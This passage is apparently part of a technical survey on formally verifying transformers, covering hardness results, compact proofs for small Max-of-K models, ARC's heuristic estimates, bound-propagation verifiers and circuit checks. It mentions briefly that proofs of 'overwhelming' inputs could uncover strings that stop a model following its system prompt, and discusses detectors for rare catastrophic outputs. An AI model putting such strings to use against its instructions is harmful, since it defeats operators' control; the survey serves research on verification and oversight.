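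The NP result for bounded texts also suggests that misbehavior is easier to prove than safety. Anyone who finds a prompt that makes the model misbehave can prove it by running the model once. Proving safety requires showing that there is no such prompt, and most complexity theorists believe that short proofs of this kind don't always exist.

### What changed when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

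In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), on which many hardness claims had rested. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. ETH was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above zero. The strong version, SETH, was the conjecture that when conditions have k variables each, no algorithm can stay substantially below 2ⁿ steps for every k.

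The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the new result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm works for every fixed k, and the exponent of its running time grows like n × log log n / √(log n), which is eventually smaller than cn for any constant c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found with no human input. Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

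None of the theorems above depends on ETH. The undecidability proofs need no unproved assumption, and neither do the completeness results, which only state that certain fast translations exist. Problems that are hard for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas an NP-complete problem lacks one only if P ≠ NP, which is still open. Bergsträßer and colleagues also write that their problem takes doubly exponential time under standard assumptions. That claim relies on an unproved assumption about computations with limited memory, which a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't contradict.

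The usual algorithm for attention takes quadratic time because it compares every pair of positions. Complexity theorists had used SETH to argue that no algorithm can accurately compute softmax attention in substantially less than quadratic time in general. Such arguments typically rely on the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether any two of n lists of zeros and ones have no 1 in the same place. SETH implied that solving it takes about n² steps.

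The premise of these arguments has failed, but as Fortnow points out, the failure of ETH and SETH doesn't make their implications false. Theorists could still assume that the orthogonal vectors problem takes quadratic time, though that assumption would be less comfortable than it was a year ago. Bill Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that similar conjectures about two other problems have also been refuted. One of them held that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps, and Anthropic now has an algorithm that takes n^1.9992.

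Even a much faster attention algorithm would matter little here, because it would save only a small part of each run and wouldn't reduce the number of prompts. The 3-SAT algorithm doesn't help either, because translating the question "is there a prompt of 4,096 tokens that makes this model misbehave?" into a formula would require variables for the intermediate results of about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. The exponent of the running time would then be in the trillions, whereas trying every prompt takes about 2⁷⁰⁴³⁰ runs with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Fortnow describes the same obstacle for the traveling salesman problem, where the translation to 3-SAT also adds too many variables.

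### Do the theorems apply to trained models?

A hardness theorem is about the worst case in a class of transformers. It doesn't rule out a proof about one model, or a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown". Engineers can routinely solve very large formulas from chip design with SAT solvers, even though 3-SAT is NP-complete, because those formulas have structure that the solvers can exploit.

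Trained transformers may also have structure that makes them easier to verify. The ones in the hardness proofs are hand-built to check tilings or maintain huge counters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes that can't encode such counters. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) hand-built a transformer that solves 3-SAT by writing out its guesses, deductions and backtracking. Transformers trained on the same written steps did well on new problems of the sizes seen in training, but had limited success on longer ones. Training apparently doesn't easily produce the algorithms that the proofs need, which must work exactly on inputs of any length.

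In experiments by Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, however, transformers readily learned rules such as "the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's". The researchers' undecidability proof depends on this kind of non-linear counting.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) gives the most direct evidence for simple structure in trained transformers. Its method rewrites a transformer as a long program in D-RASP, a language designed to mirror the architecture, then intervenes on parts of the program to find a small part that is sufficient on its own. This produced short, readable programs for small models with simple tasks. A general-purpose language model also stores a vast number of facts, so a short program probably couldn't reproduce it. The theorems don't rule out a proof about such a model, but someone would still have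 to find structure that makes the proof manageable.

### Translating transformers into simpler machines

Agarwal and colleagues (October 2026) propose looking for such structure by replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyze. A weighted automaton keeps one number for each state. Each time it reads a token, it multiplies this list by that token's fixed matrix. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing weighted automata.

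The proposal covers a single attention layer with no MLP. Agarwal and colleagues show that a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time, can compute softmax attention by updating a running average of the values and a running total of the weights, but their construction needs the last token's query from the start. To turn this network into an automaton, they fill in a table whose rows and columns are all the texts of up to θ tokens. Each entry is the network's output for the row's text followed by the column's text. If every row is a combination of r rows, an automaton with r states can reproduce the outputs exactly. Otherwise, it approximates them with a bounded error.

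Filling in the table requires the transformer's output for every text of up to 2θ tokens, which is the kind of exhaustive search a proof should avoid. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and θ = 2, the table has about 5 × 10²⁰ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required is exponential and have not applied the method to a real transformer.

Verification has progressed further for C-RASP, a small programming language whose rules can count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare such counts. According to *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), transformers should generalize to longer texts on any task that a C-RASP program can solve, at least under an idealized model of training. That makes C-RASP a plausible model of what transformers learn.

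A C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks a violation wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones. It accepts the text if there are no violations and the final counts are equal. It rejects "[ ] ] [" because there is a violation at the third bracket, even though the final counts are equal.

Jiang and colleagues (February 2026) translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, where each count becomes a variable that grows by 0 or 1 at every step. The model checker Kind 2 then uses SMT solvers to prove, for example, that two programs accept the same texts. Such a proof covers texts of every length. In tests on 18 simple languages, the software simplified a given program and proved the new version equivalent for 15 of them within the 300-second limit, spending 10 to 91 seconds on verification.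 For 11 languages, it found a program that fitted labeled examples and provably stayed within a partial specification.

Kind 2 can't succeed on every C-RASP program. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it accepts at least one text, even when the counts are nested only two deep.

For language models, the larger obstacle is that Jiang and colleagues found their programs by searching for ones that fit a set of examples, without using a transformer. Their proofs therefore apply to programs that do tasks a transformer might also do. Decompiling a trained network, as Bakalova does, could produce a program that resembles it. But a proof about that program would apply to the network only if someone also proved that the two agree on every input, which again means proving something about the network over every input.

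## Proofs covering every input of a small model

The hardness theorems do not rule out proofs about a particular trained transformer, and running a very small one on every possible input is such a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether knowing how a model works could make the proof shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it carries out.

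### Finding the largest of four numbers

The researchers trained small transformers to output the largest number in a sequence of K whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task they call Max-of-K. Each number is one token. In the main experiment K is 4, so there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, a residual stream that holds 32 numbers per position, and 8,320 weights in total.

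Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random seeds. Training used 384,000 random sequences per model, less than 2.5% of the possible ones, and took under an hour on one processor. On average, the models give the right answer for 99.92% of all sequences.

The statement to prove has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

where t is a random sequence, l is the right answer, M(t) is the model's output, and f is a score. In these experiments, f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every sequence is equally likely. The expected value E is then the model's accuracy over all inputs, and b is a guaranteed minimum. The same template works for any other score that someone can define precisely.

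Each proof uses a program, C, and a mathematical argument, Q. C reads a model's weights and returns a number. Q shows that this number never exceeds the model's accuracy, for any model with this architecture. The complete proof consists of Q and the trace of running C on a particular model's weights. Unlike the trace of a reply, this trace records how C computed a lower bound on accuracy, and it may not include any run of the model. Because Q is short and the same for every model, the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of operations C performs.

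C could return 0, which is a valid but uninformative lower bound on any model's accuracy. At the other extreme, it could run the model on all 16.8 million sequences and count the correct answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, but takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ operations for a model with only 8,320 weights. A 32-billion-parameter language model needs about twice as many operations to process 4,096 tokens.

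### Three tables in the weights

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues split the model's computation into three paths. The QK ("query" and "key") circuit determines how strongly the last position attends to each token. The OV ("output" and "value") circuit determines how each attended token changes the logits. The direct path carries the last token's embedding to the logits, bypassing the attention head.

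Apart from small effects of position, each path amounts to a 64-by-64 table. For example, one entry of the QK table is the attention score for a 50 when the last token is a 7. A program can compute all three tables by multiplying weight matrices, without running the model on any sequence.

The tables show how the models find the largest number. In the QK table, the score hardly depends on the last token, and it rises by an average of 1.24 each time the attended number increases by one. A number therefore gets about e^1.24, or 3.5, times as much attention as the next smaller one. In the OV table, each token's entry for itself is on average 21.7 higher than the others in its row, so the head copies whatever token it attends to. Entries in the direct path's table are small, at about 2.5.

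With these average figures, the 40 in the sequence 10, 25, 40, 38 gets 92% of the attention and 38 gets nearly all the rest, which puts the logit for 40 about 18 above the logit for 38. The direct path is too weak to change that. But in the sequence 39, 39, 40, 39, the 40 gets only 53% of the attention and its lead shrinks to about 1.5. Most of the difficulty in proving accuracy comes from near ties like this one.

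Copying also fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, where another entry in the row is larger. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

### From brute force to shorter proofs

A first shortcut reduces the number of sequences to check. Consider a sequence in which the largest number is 50, the last is 7 and the other two are 12 and 31. For some wrong answer, such as 31, let w stand for a token's attention weight before the softmax scales the weights to sum to one, and let d be the amount by which attending to that token, together with the direct path, favors the wrong answer over 50. Leaving positions aside, the model avoids the wrong answer exactly when

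w₅₀d₅₀ + w₁₂d₁₂ + w₃₁d₃₁ + w₇d₇ < 0.

If the middle term for 12 is at least as large as the one for 31, replacing the 31 in the sequence with a second 12 cannot lower the sum. Otherwise, replacing the 12 with a second 31 raises it. So if the model is right on both the sequence with two 12s and the sequence with two 31s, it must also be right on the original.

The program therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different tokens: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations. For each, the program assumes the least favorable order, so the result holds for any order. The number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and certifies an accuracy of 95.3% on average. The missing 4.6 percentage points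 are mostly sequences that the model gets right but for which the proof can't rule out an error.

Sub-cubic proofs avoid looping over combinations of three tokens. Because a number well below the largest one gets almost no attention, the program can treat all such numbers as if each were the worst of them. The proofs also bound the paths separately. For instance, the program finds the most harmful entry in the direct path's table once and assumes that it affects every sequence. These shortcuts reduce the computation to about 2²¹ operations, but the certified accuracy drops to 70.2%.

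Adding separate worst cases gives a loose bound when they can't occur together. Suppose a total is f(y) + g(y, z), where f is 0 for y = 1 and 10 for y = 2, while g is 10 or 11 for y = 1 and 0 or 1 for y = 2, depending on z. The smallest possible total is 10, but adding the smallest value of f to the smallest value of g gives a bound of 0, because the two values come from different y. The researchers therefore move the average of g for each y (10.5 and 0.5) into f. The smallest value of the new f is 10.5 and what remains of g never falls below −0.5, so the bound is 10. Without this trick, the same sub-cubic proof certifies only 34.9%.

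The proofs that save the most computation, which the paper calls quadratic, avoid multiplying out the QK table. They can do this because its rows are almost identical, each rising steadily with the size of the number attended to. This makes the table close to rank one. Its largest singular value, which measures the strength of its dominant pattern, is around 7,800, and the second largest is 13. The program uses only the dominant pattern and bounds the effect of the rest.

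| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic for the QK table | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |
| Quadratic for the QK and direct tables | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The quadratic proofs save hardly any operations at this size, because the program still has to multiply out the OV table, for which the researchers found no shortcut. The bounds from these proofs are weak but still informative, since always answering 63 would be right for only 6% of sequences. Gross and colleagues tested 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the shorter proofs.

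Checking every sequence of four numbers is practical, so the case for compact proofs rests on longer sequences, for which the researchers trained another 604 models. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁶ sequences of 20 numbers, and checking them all would take roughly 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof covers all of these sequences and certified an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

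### What understanding replaces

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much of a model a proof treats as a black box. It is the number of values still needed to describe the model's behavior fully, assuming that the proof's description of its structure is right. Brute force treats the model as a list of 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 64⁵ (2³⁰) values. The cubic proof needs only the three 64 × 64 tables and some small ones for position, about 13,000 values.

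Across the 102 strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. They also tended to give worse bounds, because a simpler description omits details that slightly affect the model. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for models whose QK table was closer to rank one. A bound therefore reflects the quality of the explanation as well as the model. If an explanation leaves out an important part of the network, the proof has to use the worst case for that part, which lowers the certified accuracy.

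Rounding leaves one gap in the proofs. The argument Q is about real numbers, but the program C ran in floating-point arithmetic. Closing the gap requires a limit on how much the floating-point and real-number results can differ, both for the bound and for the model's actual accuracy. Gross and colleagues think existing methods could provide this limit, but leave that to future work.

### Small errors that a proof has to add up

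Certified accuracy drops sharply because small errors can grow with each matrix multiplication, and this problem probably gets worse in larger models. Suppose that 100 numbers, each off by 0.001, pass through four 100 × 100 matrices whose entries are all either 0.1 or −0.1. If the signs of the errors match the signs in a row of the first matrix, the errors add up to 100 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.01. Each further matrix can multiply the error by ten again, so after four matrices it could be as large as 10.

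If the signs are independent, most of the errors cancel. A sum of 100 terms with random signs is typically only about ten times as large as one term, so the errors after each matrix are still around 0.001. Someone who knows only the sizes of the entries can't rule out the worst case and has to allow for an error 10,000 times larger than the typical one, so a lead of 1.5 between two logits no longer proves which is larger.

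Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the QK table, which is the product of four matrices. The rank-one approximation of the finished table is very accurate. But when they approximated each of the four matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. Multiplying the matrices out would show that the errors cancel, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that computation.

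They call this structureless noise, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. A language model has dozens of layers with non-linear steps between them, so its layers can't even be multiplied out as a single product.

### Proofs for an MLP and for ignored text

The Max-of-K models have no MLP, which makes them unusually easy to split into tables. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a model that has one. The model adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Earlier researchers found a readable algorithm for such models, but they described what the MLP computes without explaining how, in one case by enumerating its inputs.

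The new explanation is that the MLP performs numerical integration. It approximates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of many thin rectangles, with the neurons contributing to the sum. The paper supports this explanation with a formal proof. The explanation helps verification because mathematicians can bound the error of such a sum without evaluating it for each input.

Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, prove a different kind of property, namely that a model ignores part of its input. A fixed string "overwhelms" a model if the most probable next token is the same whatever other text, up to a stated length, comes between that string and a fixed final token. Their algorithm works in three steps:

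1. Compute an upper limit W on how far any logit can move when the free text changes.
2. Run the model on one example and measure the gap between its highest and second-highest logits.
3. Return "Overwhelmed" if W is less than half the gap, and "Inconclusive" otherwise.

The method is sound because the highest logit remains the highest. For example, if the two highest logits are 9 and 5 and no logit can move by more than 1.9, the first stays at or above 7.1 and all others stay at or below 6.9.

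The limit W depends mainly on how much attention the free text can receive. Suppose the exponentials in the attention softmax are at least 1 for each of 400 fixed tokens and at most 2 for each of 30 free tokens. The free text then receives at most 60/460, or 13%, of the attention, whatever tokens it contains. A longer fixed string lowers this maximum.

Stambler and colleagues proved that their algorithm is valid for arbitrary free text, but their experiments allowed only rearrangements of a given passage. Rearranging tokens doesn't change the model's normalization factors, so the bounds are much tighter. They trained a one-layer transformer with a width of 512 on news articles. One of the passages was a slightly garbled quotation from *Hamlet*, and one of the fixed strings was "what is it", repeated many times. With enough repetitions, the algorithm proved that the model would give the same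 next token for every arrangement of the passage. The 24 words of the quotation can be arranged in more than 10²¹ ways.

The guarantee covers one generated token. To extend it, the researchers added each generated token to the fixed string and ran the algorithm again. The model stayed provably overwhelmed for the *Hamlet* passage with repeated or random fixed strings. The proof failed after a few tokens for a longer passage and fixed strings from news articles.

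Such a proof usually shows that the model has a defect. For example, a model that can't distinguish two orders of the same text can't determine whether a program defines a variable before using it. The same method could uncover strings that stop a model from following its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions.

So far, these proofs cover trained transformers with only one layer. The residual stream holds 32 numbers in the Max-of-K models and 512 in Stambler and colleagues' model, while Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. Stambler and colleagues could easily extend their calculation to deeper models, but they say the resulting limits would be too loose to be useful.

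### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K experiments, doesn't expect proofs to scale. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large neural networks as unworkable in the long run. A proof has to account for every way parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behavior in question. That often means proving that some pattern is absent, which is hard throughout mathematics. For example, almost every mathematician believes that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but nobody has proved it.

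ARC proposes to reason as people do about π. In a heuristic explanation, one assumes there is no hidden pattern until someone points one out, and makes a best guess on that basis. In the example with four matrices, the estimated error would be 0.001 instead of 10. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K model that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds are.

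A guess has no proof to support it, so it needs some measure of quality. ARC uses surprise accounting, which adds two quantities in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The first quantity is how many coincidences the explanation contains, and the second is how surprising the behavior still is given the explanation.

The worked example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that always outputs TRUE. A final OR gate combines the circuit's two halves.

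- With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits.
- An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Noticing that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND costs 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25.
- The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern at 15 places. Noticing this brings the cost of the explanation to 16 bits. The two halves now tend to disagree, which raises the estimated chance of TRUE to 78%, and the total comes to 107.17 bits.
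- Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. This costs another 7 bits and completes the explanation, because one half is now the exact negation of the other, and "X or not X" is always true. The total is 23 bits.

Only the last of the three explanations is a proof. Someone who stopped after the second would still have thought FALSE possible. In other cases, ARC expects that no proof can feasibly be found and that the best explanation will treat part of the computation as random.

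Such estimates are not sound, and their errors can be enormous. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. An estimate that assumes independence would need about three million samples, whereas direct sampling would need around 10¹⁸. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. A proof that didn't establish independence could certify only that the probability is at most one in a million.

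A skeptical customer can also check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but would have to trust the kind of explanation ARC plans to use. In ARC's plan, one program builds the explanation while the model trains, and a second program uses it to make estimates without checking it. ARC argues that this is acceptable because the estimates only have to be accurate on average over the randomness of training.

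### Competing with sampling

Since 2025, ARC has judged its methods by a more concrete standard, the matching sampling principle. The principle is a conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that would let a program estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The program must be "mechanistic", meaning it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. If it runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time, it may count those 100 cases, but it may not assume that other inputs also give 1 unless the network's structure gives a reason to.

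In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), ARC's researchers reached this standard for MLPs with random weights whose inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, which is also normally distributed. If the sum's standard deviation is σ, its average after the ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, which can be calculated without running the network. In later layers, the values are no longer exactly normal and depend on one another, so the program tracks their means, variances, correlations and some more complicated statistics from layer to layer.

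For a sufficiently wide network of width n, this method takes about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, or about 330,000 weights. The best versions of the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth as many operations. They also gave usable estimates for some events 100 times rarer than sampling could detect with a similar budget. On real hardware they were often slower than sampling, because the researchers hadn't optimized them.

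In earlier work, methods that use a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*.

Networks with random weights are easier to handle than trained ones, because the complicated statistics that the program leaves out can become important during training. ARC has only a rough idea of how to find out which statistics to keep. Depth is a problem even for untrained networks. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted a contest for better methods in 2026, notes that existing methods break down as networks get deeper. Its example network has eight hidden layers.

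*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by a theorist who worked at ARC for a little over a year, raises a more basic objection. An explanation has a limited size, so the program that builds it must choose which parts of a model's behavior to cover and in how much detail. ARC plans to settle this with a score for explanation quality. The theorist considers the choice extremely hard and crucial for explaining anything interesting, and says nobody knows how to make it. If the program chose badly, it might fill the explanation with common behavior and miss the rare, dangerous behavior that the method is supposed to find.

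### Where full understanding stops

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has only 32 parameters.

One model with 10 parameters reads two numbers and has to give the position of the smaller. Its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the two coefficients differ by at most about one part in 2,000, so the model fails only when the inputs are almost equal. The error rate calculated from the coefficients is about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate, and finding it takes a handful of calculations instead of tens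 of thousands of runs. This approach doesn't extend to deeper models, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

Researchers have not yet fully explained a 432-parameter model that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units compute. Each tracks something like the largest number so far, in some cases leaving one number out. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that fit no such description, and the researchers have not explained how the errors in their approximations add up. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match sampling in estimating this model's accuracy.

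The Max-of-4 models have about 19 times as many weights, yet Gross and colleagues could certify that they are at least 95% accurate. This was possible because the models' weights combine into three tables with simple patterns, and because a lower bound on accuracy can be proved without explaining every detail. Whether such a proof is feasible therefore depends less on how many weights a model has than on how much of its computation follows patterns that someone can find.

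## Solver checks of circuits and small input regions

Gross and colleagues had to work out how their Max-of-K models operate before they could write compact proofs about them. General-purpose verifiers don't require this step. Given a network and a specification, they search automatically for a proof or a counterexample. To keep the search manageable, researchers usually limit it to inputs very close to one example, or to a circuit, the part of a network's computation that they consider responsible for one behavior.

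### Searching for a counterexample

To use an SMT solver, one writes every step of the network as an equation, then adds the limits on the input and the negation of the property. Any values that satisfy all of these formulas are a counterexample. If the solver shows that there are none, the property holds.

A simple example is a network whose input x lies between −1 and 1 and whose output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). To prove that y never exceeds 1.5, the solver searches for an x with y > 1.5. A ReLU is easy to encode because it has two cases and is linear in each. If x is at least 0, then y = x, and if x is negative, then y = −x. Either way y is at most 1, so no such x exists and the property holds.

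Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 100 ReLUs could have 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that the developers of Reluplex, an early solver, proved that verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

Bound-propagation tools avoid most of these cases by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input v lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

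ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

In the example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property in a single calculation. Keeping only a range for each ReLU would give y ≤ 2, which is too weak to prove it.

The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1, and a tool called α,β-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits a ReLU into its two cases and computes new bounds for each. It can process thousands of these subproblems at once on a GPU.

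### Why attention is harder to encode

Transformers contain operations that don't break down into a few linear cases. Softmax uses exponentials and a division. Layer normalization (LayerNorm), the usual way to rescale the residual stream, divides by the standard deviation of the stream's entries, which requires a square root. Attention poses a different obstacle. An ordinary layer multiplies an unknown activation by a known weight, but an attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the input. Attention weights and the values they multiply also both depend on the input.

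*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verifier for transformers, which encloses each of these products between two planes. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, the verifier's upper bound is qk ≤ q, though qk ≤ k is equally valid. When q is 0.9 and k is 0.2, the product is 0.18, so the first bound (0.9) is loose and the second (0.2) is tight. If the two values are swapped, the first bound is the tighter one.

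The smaller of q and k would always be the better choice, but it is not a linear function, and keeping both planes for every product makes the work grow exponentially. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) rewrites the smaller of the two as q − ReLU(q − k) and then applies the straight-line bounds for ReLU. This gives the blend (1 − α)q + αk for any α from 0 to 1. The paper's program adjusts α for each product, much as training adjusts weights. On six-layer classifiers, it certified perturbations up to 3.6 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method could.

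### Proofs about the neighborhood of one text

Most work on verifying transformers concerns robustness. Shi and colleagues trained classifiers to label reviews as positive or negative. They let the embedding of one word move in any direction by up to a distance ε, and computed the largest ε for which they could prove the label stays the same. For comparison, they measured the distance to the nearest real word that changes the label.

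On Yelp reviews, the certified distance averaged 48% of that comparison distance for a model with one layer, 14% with two layers and 7% with three. On a set of film reviews, the percentage fell from 69% to 29%. The true safe distance lies between these two distances, so the proofs quickly lose precision as layers are added. Shi and colleagues also removed the standard deviation from LayerNorm, which made the models easier to verify. They left out BERT, a widely used pre-trained model, because it was too hard to verify tightly. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes an attempt to find the exact smallest perturbation that changes a transformer's answer, instead of a lower bound.

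The models being verified have grown slowly since then. Liu and colleagues verified classifiers with up to six layers, most of them again without the standard deviation, and the four-layer model TinyBERT. They describe the field as still "at a very early stage".

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on an annual competition for verification tools. One benchmark has two transformer image classifiers, with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They use batch normalization, which rescales by fixed numbers after training, instead of LayerNorm. The task is to prove that the label stays the same when every color value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. Another benchmark uses a network with 138 million parameters and no attention, although some of its tasks change only one pixel.

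Memory also limits these tools, because they store bounds for every neuron as well as the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights across two GPUs and got bitwise identical bounds with 34–39% less peak memory on wide networks. But when the tool also had to split cases, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights.

Verifiers can contain errors, and the competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. α,β-CROWN won in 2026. Second place went to vibecheck, which two developers created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Rounding can also affect verdicts, because an input very close to the boundary may violate the property in one implementation and satisfy it in another. The organizers therefore run every proposed counterexample in one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this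 makes borderline verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the implementation.

The largest language models in this line of work are versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept LayerNorm and softmax in place and let every number in every token's embedding change by up to 0.002. For 45 of 50 inputs to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, they certified that the most probable next token stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates. When they compared it with the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they could certify only 20 of the 50 inputs. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, they examined only the attention in the second layer. In 41% of cases, they certified that a position's main attention target stayed the same. Each input took about 45 minutes.

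These certificates fall short of proof. To carry the bounds through several layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate the network by a linear function, estimate the error from samples, and double that estimate for safety. An adversarial search found no counterexample to any certificate, but the true error could still exceed the doubled estimate. The certificates also cover only tiny perturbations. The researchers calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the only actual text in a region that small is the original prompt.

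The method is more informative about claims from interpretability research. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2 small's first layer as "duplicate-token heads", which attend to a previous occurrence of the same word. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts with perturbations of up to 0.0005. They certified that one head kept its main target on all 60 prompts, but could certify this for the other head on only one prompt. These first-layer results don't depend on the sampled estimate. The earlier finding has stronger support for the first head, although a failed certificate doesn't prove that the second head's attention shifts.

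### Proving that a circuit matches its network

Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing activations in the rest of the network with zeros or averages ("patching") and checking whether the output stays about the same on some examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the output stays about the same across whole regions of inputs. The method joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier has to show that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance.

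Their algorithm starts with the full network and removes one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds. For comparison, they also ran it with a check on sampled inputs instead of a proof, then tested whether the resulting circuits matched the network throughout the region. The networks were small image classifiers and a network for steering taxiing aircraft.

| Images | Circuits from sampling that held throughout the region | Time per circuit with sampling | Time per circuit with proof |
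|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Taxiway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

All the circuits found with proofs matched the network throughout the region, and they were only slightly larger than those found without proofs. A circuit can pass every sampled check and still differ from its network on inputs that look almost identical to the sampled ones.

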